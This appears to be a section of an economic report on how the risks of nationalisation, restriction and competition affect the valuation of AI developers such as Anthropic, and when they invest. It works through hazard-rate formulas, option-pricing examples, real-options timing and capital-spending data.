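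Damodaran named regulatory change among the risks, along with Anthropic's computing commitments and cuts to companies' AI spending in a recession. His slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) describe how public hostility could raise costs across the industry, for instance through more expensive data centres, rules that preserve jobs, or special taxes on AI income. All of these can be included in a forecast of cash flows. A government takeover would need the extra step he used for Aramco. A 10% chance of a takeover that left the owners with 30% of the value would reduce his $1.48 trillion valuation by 7%, or about $104 billion. Cutting his revenue forecast from $1 trillion to $930 billion would have roughly the same effect.

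In *Anthropic*, a note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) scores the AI developer out of ten on five weighted dimensions. The last column of the table below compares each dimension with the risks this report covers.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Takeover, restriction or rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital efficiency | 20% | 6.5 | None |
| Revenue quality | 25% | 9.2 | None directly |
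| Compute independence | 15% | 8.0 | Partly rivals: a major supplier, SpaceX, owns xAI |
| Governance optionality | 20% | 8.0 | None: covers Anthropic's own legal structure and voting control |
| Moat durability | 20% | 9.0 | Rivals |
| Total | 100% | 8.2 | |

Rolfes therefore takes rivals into account, but no dimension measures the risk of a takeover or a restriction. PitchBook published the note on June 9, three days before the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

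Rolfes used a discount rate of 12% and assumed growth of 3% a year after 2030. He estimated that Anthropic would need free cash flow (the cash left after all costs and investment) of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030 to be worth $965 billion. He valued the company at $180 billion to $290 billion in his bear case, $550 billion to $875 billion in his base case, and $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion in his bull case. The cases differ in profit margin and revenue.

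Rolfes attached no probabilities to these cases, so they don't form a probability tree. Suppose an investor gives the bear and bull cases 25% each and the base case 50%. The midpoints of the three ranges then give the company an expected value of $765 billion. If there is also a 5% chance of a takeover that leaves owners with 30% of the company's value, and it is equally likely in every case, the expected value falls to $738 billion. If the takeover can happen only in the bull case, but its overall chance is still 5%, the expected value falls to $716 billion.

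In a later interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes said, "I don't think regulatory is a hurdle, per se." He thought regulation only sets standards that the company has to meet in each country, and that computing and energy are bigger obstacles. By then the government had kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days. But he thought an AI system acting outside its owner's control could lead to tighter regulation and slower releases. He also expected Nvidia's cheap open models to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, because Nvidia can give models away to sell more chips.

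Bankers used a quicker method, comparing Anthropic with listed companies. A Reuters story carried by Euronext names Palantir, then valued at 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and Cloudflare, both at 41.6 times. Valuing Anthropic at another company's multiple builds in the political risk investors see in that company, and Palantir gets on much better with the Pentagon than Anthropic does. An investor also can't work out the discount for political risk from the gap between two multiples. Tunguz, in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, put Anthropic at 17 times the next year's revenue and Palantir at 49 times, although Anthropic was growing nearly three times as fast. Tunguz's explanations include Anthropic's huge need for capital and doubts about its future profit, which could account for much of the gap.

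Valuations of Anthropic differ by far more than any of these adjustments. The research firm New Constructs thinks the company may be worth $144 billion, about a tenth of Damodaran's figure (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, doubts that anybody can value the company by forecasting its cash flows, because the inputs matter much more than the mathematics. He suspects that the difference between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion depends on whether an analyst assumes permanent growth of 3% or 3.5%. He exaggerates, since the extra half point adds only about 6% at a discount rate of 12%, but he is right that nobody knows the inputs. It is easier to estimate what share of a company's value the three risks take away, whatever that value is.

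### A yearly hazard and a recovery fraction

Suppose a company's profit is now *π* a year and grows at a rate *g*, and the discount rate *r* is higher than *g*. Without any of the three risks, the company is worth

*π* / (*r* − *g*).

At a discount rate of 12% and growth of 4%, that is 12.5 times this year's profit. Now give each risk *i* a hazard rate *λᵢ* and a recovery fraction *kᵢ*, and write Λ for the sum of the hazard rates. The chance that nothing has happened by year *t* is e^(−Λ*t*). (These are continuous rates, so a hazard of 10% means a 9.5% chance over a whole year.)

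The owners receive profits until the first event and then a final payment. The chance that the profits have stopped grows at the rate Λ, which lowers their present value just as a higher discount rate would, to

*π* / (*r* − *g* + Λ).

If event *i* happens in year *t*, the undisturbed company would by then be worth *π*e^(*gt*) / (*r* − *g*), and the owners keep a fraction *kᵢ* of that. Weighting this by the chance of the event at each date, discounting it, and adding up over all dates gives

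[*λᵢkᵢ* / (*r* − *g*)] × [*π* / (*r* − *g* + Λ)].

Adding the profits to the payments for all the risks, and dividing by the undisturbed value, leaves the share of value that remains:

(*r* − *g* + Σ*λᵢkᵢ*) / (*r* − *g* + Σ*λᵢ*).

The inputs below are illustrative and are not forecasts. The discount rate is 12% and growth is 4%. A takeover has a hazard of 2% a year and leaves owners with 0.3 of the value. A severe restriction has a hazard of 10% and leaves 0.8, and a successful competitor has a hazard of 10% and leaves 0.4. The share that remains is

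(0.08 + 0.006 + 0.08 + 0.04) / (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.206 / 0.30,

or about 69%. Of the 31% that the owners lose, competition accounts for 20 percentage points, restriction for 6.7 and takeover for 4.7.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Share left | Higher value | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate (12%) | 10% | 66.4% | 14% | 70.6% |
| Growth (4%) | 2% | 70.6% | 6% | 66.4% |
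| Takeover hazard (2%) | 1% | 70.0% | 4% | 66.3% |
| Takeover recovery (0.3) | 0.1 | 67.3% | 0.5 | 70.0% |
| Restriction hazard (10%) | 5% | 66.4% | 20% | 71.5% |
| Restriction recovery (0.8) | 0.6 | 62.0% | 1.0 | 75.3% |
| Competitor hazard (10%) | 5% | 74.4% | 20% | 61.5% |
| Competitor recovery (0.4) | 0.2 | 62.0% | 0.6 | 75.3% |

The recovery fractions for restriction and competition have equal effects here because the two hazards are equal. But the fraction after a rival's success is the most important risk input because it is much harder to guess. It could be as low as 0.2 if prices collapse or as high as 0.8 if most customers stay, and at 0.8 the share left would be 82%. Takeover matters less because it is unlikely in this example, but with a takeover hazard of 6% a year, close to the Manifold traders' figure for Anthropic, the share left would be 64%.

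The discount rate matters more than the table suggests, because the table shows shares rather than absolute values. After allowing for the three risks, the company is worth 11.1 times this year's profit at a discount rate of 10%, 8.6 times at 12% and 7.1 times at 14%.

One row of the table looks wrong. When the hazard of restriction doubles, the share left goes up. This happens because the formula stops at the first event. A restriction leaves owners with a safe 80%, so it rescues them from a competitor who would have left them with 40%. In reality a restricted company can still lose its customers to a rival the following year. Suppose instead that each restriction takes a fifth off all present and future profits and the company carries on, facing the same risks as before. The restriction then drops out of the top line of the formula and adds only 0.10 × (1 − 0.8) to the bottom:

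(0.08 + 0.006 + 0.04) / (0.08 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.126 / 0.22,

or 57%. More restrictions now always make the owners poorer.

The answer also depends on what the recovery fraction is a fraction of. In the main formula it is the undisturbed value, which nobody can observe. A court that awarded a fraction of the market price would award less, because the price already reflects the other dangers. If all three fractions applied to the market price just before the event, the share left would be

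(*r* − *g*) / (*r* − *g* + Σ*λᵢ*(1 − *kᵢ*)) = 0.08 / 0.174,

or 46%. This is the same as adding 9.4 percentage points, the expected yearly loss, to the discount rate. So a higher discount rate can be exactly right, provided that the hazards never change and the owners always recover a fixed fraction of the market price.

### When the state can buy at a set price

The hazard formula treats a takeover as a random event, but a government chooses when to act. If it can take a company for a set payment, it holds something like a call option, the right to buy an asset at a price fixed in advance. Arvind Mahajan's 1990 article *Pricing Expropriation Risk* applies option pricing to this problem. The compensation is the fixed price, and the shares are worth what they would be without the risk of a takeover, minus what the option costs the owners.

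Consider a company worth 100 today that will be worth either 200 or 50 in a year. The state can then buy it for 120. At 200 it buys and gains 80, and at 50 it leaves the company alone. Ignoring interest, today's price of 100 is fair if investors give the good outcome a weight of one third, since 200/3 + 2 × 50/3 is 100. The option is therefore worth 80/3, or 26.7, and the owners' shares are worth 73.3. (An investor could get the same result as the state by buying 53% of the company and borrowing 26.7 to help pay for it. That also costs 26.7, so the option can't be worth anything else.)

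If the company will instead be worth either 130 or 80, the state gains only 10 by buying in the good outcome, which has a weight of 0.4, so the option is worth 4. Both companies trade at 100, but the owners of the more uncertain one lose almost seven times as much. The value of a developer that may be about to build a transformative system is extremely uncertain.

The state's option to buy the company is worthless if the state must pay the market value on the day it buys, because it can never pay less than the company is worth. The option becomes valuable when the price stays fixed while the company grows, as it does when the payment is based on three years of past profits, like the one the railways' owners received.

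Schwartz and Trolle (2008) priced a more realistic option of this kind in *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts*. In their model, the government can seize an oil field on any date, which makes the option "American-style". But a state company may produce oil less efficiently, the government may have to pay compensation, and the seizure may frighten investors in the rest of the economy. With reasonable inputs and oil market conditions close to those of recent years, they found that the option could be worth a substantial amount.

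Because of the extra costs, the owners can lose far more than the state gains. In the example, suppose the company would be worth only 70% as much in state hands and the seizure would do 10 of damage elsewhere. When the company reaches 200, the state pays 120 for something worth 140 to it and gains 10 after subtracting the damage. The owners lose 80. If more staff would leave, reducing the company's worth in state hands to 60%, the state would lose 10 by seizing it, so it would leave the company alone and the owners would lose nothing.

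Being able to choose when to nationalise also gives the state a reason to wait. The company might fail, in which case the state will have avoided paying for it, or it might become even more valuable. But the owners collect the profits while the state waits, so the state has most reason to act when the company is already earning a great deal and has little room left to grow.

Oil suits this method because futures prices indicate roughly how much its price is likely to move. No such market exists for the abilities of AI models. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a government acts for military reasons.

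### Why an average probability can mislead

An option holder acts only when the company does well, and the same pattern can appear in a simple tree. Take a project that will be worth 5,000 with a probability of 10% and 100 otherwise. On average it is worth

0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 590.

Add a 5% chance that the state takes it without compensation. If the takeover is equally likely whether the project succeeds or fails, it removes 5% of the average and leaves 560.5. But if the state is interested only in a success, the whole 5% falls on the 10% of cases in which the project is worth 5,000. Half of the successes are then lost to the owners, and the project is worth

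0.05 × 5,000 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 340.

The overall chance of a takeover is 5% in both cases, but the loss rises from 29.5 to 250. A forecaster could be right about the 5% and still give an investor a badly wrong valuation. The table adds two more ways of distributing the same 5%.

| Chance of takeover after success | Chance of takeover after failure | Value to owners |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% | 585 |
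| 5% | 5% | 560.5 |
| 20% | 3.3% | 487 |
| 50% | 0% | 340 |

The top row describes a government that only rescues failures, and it costs the owners very little. The lower rows are closer to the nationalisation that Damodaran has in mind in *Country Risk*, where a business does well and the state then takes it for much less than its fair value. In general,

expected loss = average probability × average value + covariance,

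where the covariance measures how far the chance of a takeover rises with the value of the project. It is zero when the two are unrelated. In the bottom row it is 220.5, against 29.5 for the first term. Compensation would help, but it would have to be generous. The state would need to pay about 88% of what a successful project was worth before the bottom row cost owners as little as the second.

An investor can combine this with the hazard formula by using a different takeover rate in each scenario. Suppose the rate is 10% a year if the project succeeds and 1.1% if it doesn't, which averages 2%, and the other inputs are unchanged. The owners keep 61% of the project's value if it succeeds and 70% if it doesn't, so the project is worth about 365. Using the average rate of 2% in both scenarios would overstate its value at 405.

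Risk measures based on the spread of results, such as the standard deviation, can be even more misleading. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) adjusts the value of an AI investment for risk by taking its expected value and subtracting its standard deviation multiplied by a number for how much the investor dislikes risk. Without a takeover, the project's standard deviation is 1,470. With the 5% chance of a takeover concentrated on success, it falls to about 1,070 because the state has removed half of the very good outcomes, so the project counts as less risky by this measure. Tomei and colleagues warn that their formula may miss regulatory risks, and this is one way it could do so.

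### Where the calculations stop working

The formula for the undisturbed value works only if profit growth stays below the discount rate for ever. If profit grew at 15% a year and the discount rate were 12%, each year's profit would be worth more today than the previous year's, and the total would be infinite. No company can grow faster than the economy indefinitely, but a developer can for a while. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by 62% to 73% a year until 2030 to justify a valuation of $965 billion.

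An analyst can handle this by splitting the forecast into two periods. Suppose profit grows by about 49% a year (a continuous rate of 40%) for five years, and by 4% after that. With the same hazards and recovery fractions as in the main example, the risks leave 64% of the value instead of 69%. The share is lower because more of the value comes from later years, which are exposed to the risks for longer.

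Assuming a constant hazard can also cause a large error. Suppose the only danger is a takeover without compensation, and the hazard is 1% a year for the first five years and 5% a year after that. With a discount rate of 12% and growth of 4%, the company keeps about 71% of its undisturbed value. An investor who extrapolated the 1% hazard from the first five years would estimate 89%.

Double counting is easier to miss, because the same risk can enter a valuation in several places. Damodaran's forecast for Anthropic depends on how much of the AI market the company can win, so it already allows for competitors. Applying the 10% hazard for a rival to his $1.48 trillion figure would count competition twice. Similarly, if the discount rate includes a premium for political risk, applying a separate hazard for political risk would count it twice.

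Market prices, too, already include the risks. At its final offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. If buyers shared the illustrative assumptions, that figure was already reduced for the risks, and the undisturbed value would be $1.5 trillion divided by 0.687, or about $2.2 trillion. Multiplying the $1.5 trillion by 69% would then count the risks twice and make the shares wrongly appear overpriced.

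All these methods also assume that a dollar is worth the same to the investor in every outcome, but transformative AI could change that. OpenAI used to warn investors in its for-profit arm that it might be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence. If the system made most goods almost free, an extra dollar of profit would buy little that the investor lacked. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to the investor when the project succeeds. The success then counts as 2,500 instead of 5,000, and the project is worth 340 to that investor, the same as when the state takes half of the successes. The adjustment can also raise the project's value, because if AI drove wages down and the investor had lived on a salary, the profits would matter more in that outcome than they do now.

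A catastrophe that killed everyone would make the shares worthless, but it would do the same to bonds, houses and cash. Suppose the chance is 15%, which is within the range that Dario Amodei has given. Shares and bonds would both lose 15% of their expected value, so an investor can leave this outcome out of a comparison between them. For the same reason, a high share price is not evidence that the danger is small.

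## How the risks change how much is invested, and when

Lower expected profits normally reduce investment, but the risks of nationalisation, regulation and competition also affect when developers invest. A developer that fears nationalisation or regulation has a reason to wait until the government's plans are clearer. Fear of a rival is a reason to invest now, even if the developer would expect a larger profit from waiting if it had no competitors.

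### Waiting for a government decision

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argue in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that the option to invest later has value when a company can postpone a project, can't recover what it spends and doesn't know how the project will turn out. A company that invests today gives up that option, so it should invest only if the expected profit is large enough to make up for the loss.

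Suppose a new system costs a developer 100, none of which it can get back. In a year the government will decide whether to restrict such systems, and the odds are even. The project would be worth 200 without the restriction and 50 with it. If the developer starts now, its expected profit is

0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 − 100 = 25.

If it waits, it will build only if the government decides against the restriction. At a discount rate of 10%, waiting is worth

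0.5 × (200 − 100) / 1.1 = 45.5.

So it should wait, even though starting now would be profitable on average. Waiting avoids a loss of 50 in half of all cases, which is worth 25 on average, and receiving the profit a year late costs only 4.5.

The developer delays more because it might learn something by waiting than because the project's average value is lower. If it knew that a tax would leave the project worth 125, the same as the average here, it would start at once and make 25, because the same profit a year later would be worth only 22.7 today.

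A harsher restriction makes waiting more attractive because it lowers the value of starting now but not the value of waiting. If the restricted project would be worth 20, starting now is worth 10, while waiting is still worth 45.5 because a developer that waits never builds under a restriction. Compensation makes starting now more attractive. The developer would start at once if it could count on keeping at least 91 after a restriction, but American courts seldom award owners any compensation for restrictions.

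In this example, the developer waits a year only if the chance of a restriction is above about 15%.

### When a rival will not wait

The next case adds an identical competitor. Without the restriction, each project is worth 170 if both developers start in the same year. If one starts a year earlier, its project is worth 190 and the other's is worth 110. The restriction would apply to both developers and leave each with 50. The table shows one developer's expected profit for two chances of restriction.

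| What the rival does | Start now (50% chance) | Wait (50% chance) | Start now (30% chance) | Wait (30% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no rival | 25 | 45.5 | 55 | 63.6 |
| Starts now | 10 | 4.5 | 34 | 6.4 |
| Waits a year | 20 | 31.8 | 48 | 44.5 |

If the chance of restriction is 50%, a developer with no competitor waits and expects a profit of 45.5. If a rival is starting now, the developer starts now too and expects a profit of 10. Competition brings its spending forward by a year, even though it cuts its expected profit by more than three quarters. With a rival, the developer waits only if the chance of restriction is above about 55%, compared with 15% without one.

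The bottom row shows that trust between the developers can matter. If the chance of restriction is 50%, a developer that is sure its rival will wait does better by waiting too. If the chance is 30%, it starts now whatever its rival does. Each developer then makes 34, but each would have made 44.5 if both had waited. A government could therefore leave all developers better off by telling them to wait for its decision, provided that the order reached every serious competitor and the decision came on time.

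A developer can also spend early to discourage a rival from competing. Once it has paid for its data centres, it will keep selling at any price that covers its running costs, so a newcomer that still has to pay for data centres may decide not to enter. Early buyers also get scarce chips and electricity that a rival then has to do without. But spending that can't be undone weakens a developer's position with the government, as the obsolescing bargain predicts, so spending early to deter rivals may leave the developer more exposed to nationalisation or regulation.

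### Spending more than the prize is worth

Early spending can also turn into too much spending. In a simple model of a contest, each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total that all of them spend. If the prize is worth 100 and there are four developers, each does best by spending 18.75. They spend 75 between them and each expects a profit of 6.25. Had they all agreed to spend 1, their chances would have been the same and each could have expected 24. (Real spending on AI is less wasteful than this, since it also brings a better system sooner.)

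The threat of a state takeover reduces spending in such a race, but no developer drops out because all of them face the same threat. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the state takes the winner's system without paying for it. The prize's expected value then falls from 100 to 80, each developer spends 15, and total spending falls from 75 to 60.

Total spending can also exceed the prize of 100. If each of the four developers believes it has a 40% chance of winning, each may be willing to spend almost 40, for a total of nearly 160. Overspending can also happen when developers judge their chances accurately but have already spent heavily. A developer that has spent 60 and is about to lose will reasonably spend another 30 if that raises its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, because it can't recover the 60 either way. If its only rival reasons in the same way, the two will have spent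 180. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik turned this problem into a party game in which people bid for a dollar and the second-highest bidder also has to pay.

Earlier technologies produced this kind of excess on a large scale. The World Bank's *AI's Political Impact* (2026), a chapter of its yearly World Development Report, reports that American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. In 2002 only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use, and 23 companies went bankrupt. Demand eventually caught up, but too late for many of the people who had paid for the cables. The wrong forecast probably caused more of the excess than a race for a single prize did, though the two causes are hard to separate because several companies were building for the same customers.

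### Getting the money back sooner

The threat of a takeover can change what a developer builds even when it doesn't stop the developer from going ahead. Suppose a developer can spend 100 on either of two projects. One earns 55 a year for three years, perhaps by selling a new model as widely as possible straight away. The other earns 25 a year for ten years, perhaps by developing medicines.

| Yearly chance of takeover without payment | Value of the three-year project | Value of the ten-year project |
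|---|---|---|
| 0% | 136.8 | 153.6 |
| 10% | 111.9 | 97.4 |

The slower project is the better one without the threat of takeover, but if the chance of takeover is 10% each year, it is no longer worth its cost, while the quick one still makes a profit. The developer spends 100 on either project, so the threat doesn't change total spending.

A developer that fears a later restriction also has a reason to release early. Sales made before the rule takes effect are safe, and officials may find it harder to withdraw a system once hospitals and banks depend on it. But the developer might then do less testing, which would raise the chance of an accident that leads to a harsh rule. An early release would also show the government how valuable the system is.

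Leasing equipment limits the loss if somebody stops the project, but the flexibility costs money. Suppose three years of computing cost 90 under a fixed contract, or 40 a year under one that the developer can cancel after the first year. Leaving discounting aside, the cancellable contract costs 120 if nothing goes wrong and 40 if the government halts the project after a year. It is cheaper on average only if the chance of a halt is above 37.5%. The owner of the data centre would have to find another tenant after a cancellation, so will charge more if a halt seems likely. This may be one reason developers still sign long fixed contracts in a year when the government has shown it is willing to interfere.

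### Sudden changes and steady rules

The World Bank's chapter argues that companies fear sudden rule changes more than regulation itself, since they routinely invest in heavily regulated industries. A company that can't predict how a state will use its power may ask for a higher return, commit for a shorter time, or not invest at all. It may also transfer less technology to the country. The World Bank thinks the obsolescing bargain makes this worse for data centres and chip factories.

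The argument is plausible, but the chapter supports it only with older work on that bargain, not with measurements. Elections provide better evidence, because they make policy uncertain on a date that companies don't choose. In a 2012 study of 48 countries, Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook reported that companies invested 4.8% less on average in national election years than in other years. Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion later found that policy uncertainty also reduces investment in the United States, especially at companies whose investments are hard to reverse. Dixit and Pindyck's theory predicts this pattern, and AI data centres seem likely to fit it.

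Neither study compares uncertainty with a strict but stable rule, and stable rules can also reduce investment. European lawmakers adopted the GDPR two years before it took effect, but investment in young technology companies still fell sharply. The evidence supports the claim that unpredictability does harm of its own, but it doesn't show that predictable regulation has little effect.

Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, explain why a government might pay extra to be predictable. In their example, a company has to spend 6 on a project that earns 1 in each of two periods, so it needs a subsidy averaging 4. The government doesn't yet know whether subsidies will be cheap or twice as expensive. Its cheapest plan is to pay 8 if they turn out cheap and nothing otherwise. But the company would then wait a period to find out, and invest only if it was going to receive the 8. To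 get the investment at once, the government has to promise 5 if subsidies are cheap and 3 if they are expensive. This raises its expected cost from 4 to 5.5, even though the average subsidy is still 4.

The company in this example doesn't dislike risk, and once it has invested it cares only about the average payment. The government's only reason for offering steadier payments is to remove the reward for waiting to invest. Choi and colleagues present a theory and don't test it.

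Some governments already offer this kind of certainty. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data-centre companies, according to the World Bank. US AI policy in 2026 offered little certainty, with an unpublished testing framework and an export order that took effect immediately. A developer can respond to that uncertainty only by waiting, which is expensive when it has rivals, or by keeping its commitments short.

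Local officials can also be unpredictable. In 2025, local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth more than $156 billion, according to a count cited by the World Bank.

### How biological anchors treats investment

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive depend partly on how much somebody will pay to build it. The best-known early model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra used comparisons with biology (the "anchors"), such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate how much computation training a transformative model would take. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that the report uses the date when that computation becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date when the system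 arrives.

In his summary *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky asks when training will be "cheap enough that we can expect someone to do it". According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, that depends on hardware prices, progress in algorithms and willingness to spend. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of US economic output (about $315 billion today).

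Cotra's model doesn't specify who makes the investment or whether they will keep the profit. It has no separate inputs for nationalisation, regulation or competition, and Cotra set aside outside events that might halt normal AI research. A user who wanted to include nationalisation could do so only by lowering the model's forecast of willingness to spend.

Cutting spending delays transformative AI less than one might expect. Suppose spending doubles every two years, while the price of computing and the amount of computing a given model needs each halve every two and a half years. The computing that the biggest buyer can afford, measured by what it achieves, then doubles about every nine months. If fear of nationalisation permanently halved spending, transformative AI would arrive about nine months later. A 90% cut would delay it by about two and a half years.

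These delays are small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation is needed. Cotra told Filan that the estimates covered about 22 orders of magnitude, and halving spending is a change of less than a third of one order of magnitude. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* also attributes much of the difference between Cotra's results and those based on a 2022 forecasting tournament to different expectations about how quickly computing would get cheaper.

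Nine months is probably too short, though, because the calculation assumes that hardware and algorithms improve at the same speed regardless of investment. If owners expected to lose the profits, chipmakers would have fewer orders and developers would hire fewer researchers, so hardware and algorithms would improve more slowly. A model of how political risk affects AI also has to make those improvements depend on investment.

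### How GATE chooses investment

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a computer model of the whole economy in which spending on research improves chips and software, cheaper computing lets AI do more of people's work, and the extra output pays for more investment. The user can change the assumptions and see how they affect growth, automation and spending.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary "social planner" controls the entire economy and decides how much to invest. It aims to maximise the total value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. The investment it recommends depends on the user's settings, but with the defaults it is trillions of dollars, far more than companies were spending when Epoch AI released the model.

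The planner values a project's benefits equally, whoever receives the income. Suppose an investment of 100 produces benefits worth 150, and there is a 40% chance that the state will take the project, pay nothing and run it equally well. The planner still counts the full 150 and invests, but a private owner expects only 0.6 × 150 = 90, which is less than the investment, and doesn't. If the state would run the project only 70% as well, the planner's figure falls to 132, still enough to justify investing. A rival that forces prices down doesn't change the planner's figure either, because customers gain what the owner loses.

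Adding a hazard rate to *GATE* would therefore do little unless companies that can lose their profits also replaced the planner. A takeover hazard would then act like a higher discount rate on private investment. It would reduce spending on chips and research from the first year, and slower improvement in both would make later investment less attractive, so the effect would grow over time.

Epoch AI lists the absence of competing companies among *GATE*'s limitations, noting that the model can't show how market power would affect a company's decision to hold back a new capability or release it faster. Leaving out takeovers probably makes the recommended investment too high as a forecast of what companies will do, while leaving out races could make it too low.

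Some features of the model approximate the missing risks. Users can limit the size of training runs or tax hardware, but the planner knows about these rules in advance, so they resemble steady regulation more than a sudden order. An optional setting could roughly represent competition from imitators by making the planner undervalue research, as a company would if others could copy its results. With this setting at 2, the planner values each dollar of research as if it were fifty cents. The setting does not change how the planner values data centres.

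Another optional setting makes the planner unsure how much work AI will eventually be able to do. The planner then invests less or later, and revises its plans as it sees what AI achieves. The same logic applies to waiting for a government decision, but this setting covers only uncertainty about the technology, not the risk of losing ownership of the data centres.

### What the spending of 2025 and 2026 implies

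Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, inferring expectations from spending. Their data come mostly from company accounts and management forecasts, but they estimated the 2027 figures themselves from each company's contracts and plans. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024. Forecast spending for 2026 equals about 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s.

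To get from this spending to a productivity jump of 2.7, they first estimate what the companies already had. They assume that equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it wears out annually, and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced what wore out. The companies therefore had capital worth 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend $2,452 billion in total, partly to reach a new level of capital and partly to replace what wears out along the way. The ratio of the new level to the old is

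(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69.

In the model, the capital a company wants rises in proportion to productivity, so productivity must also have risen by a factor of 2.69. The new level of capital is about $1.67 trillion.

Wachter and Wachter set investors' required return at 15% a year, so each dollar of capital has to bring in 40 cents a year, with 15 cents for investors and 25 cents to replace worn-out equipment. On $1.67 trillion of capital, that comes to about $670 billion a year, including $250 billion for investors. The $670 billion is about ten times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, and it is a minimum because they assume that the last unit of capacity only breaks even.

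The first jump could be smaller than the estimated 2.7 if the companies were already building for a further jump after 2027. But some of their 2022 spending went on warehouses and offices. Excluding that spending means they started with less AI equipment, so the jump must be larger.

Over-investment is a more serious problem for the method. Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that companies in a winner-take-all research race can together spend more than they would if they cooperated. The five companies may each be building for a market share that they cannot all have. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The jump needed to justify its spending then ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so most of the companies would still have to expect a large jump. They also accept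 that the whole expansion could be a bubble.

The model does not include takeovers or restrictions. The 15% required return might include some allowance for political risk, but a steady risk would not change the estimate of 2.7. The required return cancels out when it is the same before and after the jump, so the estimate would be the same at 10%.

A risk that has grown since 2022 would change how much is invested. In the model, the amount of capital companies want is proportional to the yearly cost of holding it (the 40 cents) raised to the power −1.5. An expected yearly loss from political or competitive risks adds to that cost. The table uses the illustrative hazards and recovery fractions from the valuation example, and the higher takeover hazard of 6% a year.

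| Risk added since 2022 | Expected loss per year | Capital, for a given jump | Jump needed to justify the actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 2.7 |
| Takeover, hazard of 2% | 1.4% | 95% | 2.8 |
| Takeover, hazard of 6% | 4.2% | 86% | 3.1 |
| Takeover, restriction and rivals | 9.4% | 73% | 3.7 |

A takeover hazard of 2% a year reduces the capital companies want by only 5%, because equipment that wears out in four years has to pay for itself quickly anyway. All three risks together reduce it by about a quarter. That estimate fits a single developer better than the five companies combined, because customers who leave one company may move to another of the five.

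### Why high spending does not prove that investors feel safe

The last column of the table also shows why nobody can infer investors' fears from their spending alone. Companies that expect a jump of 2.7 and no new risk would spend the same as companies that expect a jump of 3.7 and a loss of 9.4% a year.

Fear of a rival can even increase spending. In the example of the two developers, the one that invests immediately expects a profit of 10 and believes there is an even chance of a severe restriction. An outsider who saw only the spending might wrongly conclude that the developer thought the government posed no risk.

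The prospect of a government takeover can also raise investment, if investors expect the takeover to be a rescue. Suppose a project costs 100 and has an even chance of being worth 180 or nothing. It is worth 90 on average, so nobody should build it. If owners expect the government to step in after a failure and leave them with 30, the average rises to 105 and they go ahead. This expectation has some basis, since AIG's shareholders kept about a fifth of their company after its rescue. Lenders who expect the government to repay them will also charge less interest, which makes it easier to borrow for a project that is worth less than it costs.

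Much of the money also comes from companies that would lose less in a takeover than a developer's owners would. Amazon's planned spending for 2027, for example, is based partly on computing it has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the government took over Anthropic, Amazon would lose money on its Anthropic shares, but the government would still need somewhere to run Claude and would probably keep renting Amazon's data centres. Amazon's capital spending is therefore better evidence about future demand for computing than about who will keep the profits from AI.

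Some of the spending also reflects decisions that companies made before the threats became obvious. Spending in 2027, for example, will depend partly on what managers believed in 2025. Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started were worth $92.7 billion in June 2025 and $196.6 billion in March 2026. The buildings will open between 2026 and 2031, even if Microsoft's views on export controls or public stakes have changed since it signed.

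The terms of new contracts may be more informative than the totals. A developer that expected the government to stop it would want short leases and the right to cancel. Anthropic's contracts with termination rights or other conditions cover less than a quarter of the $895.4 billion it had committed by October 2026, and some of its payments run to 2045. That suggests it was more worried about running out of computing power than about a government takeover. However, its suppliers may have refused more flexible terms because they have their own buildings to pay for.
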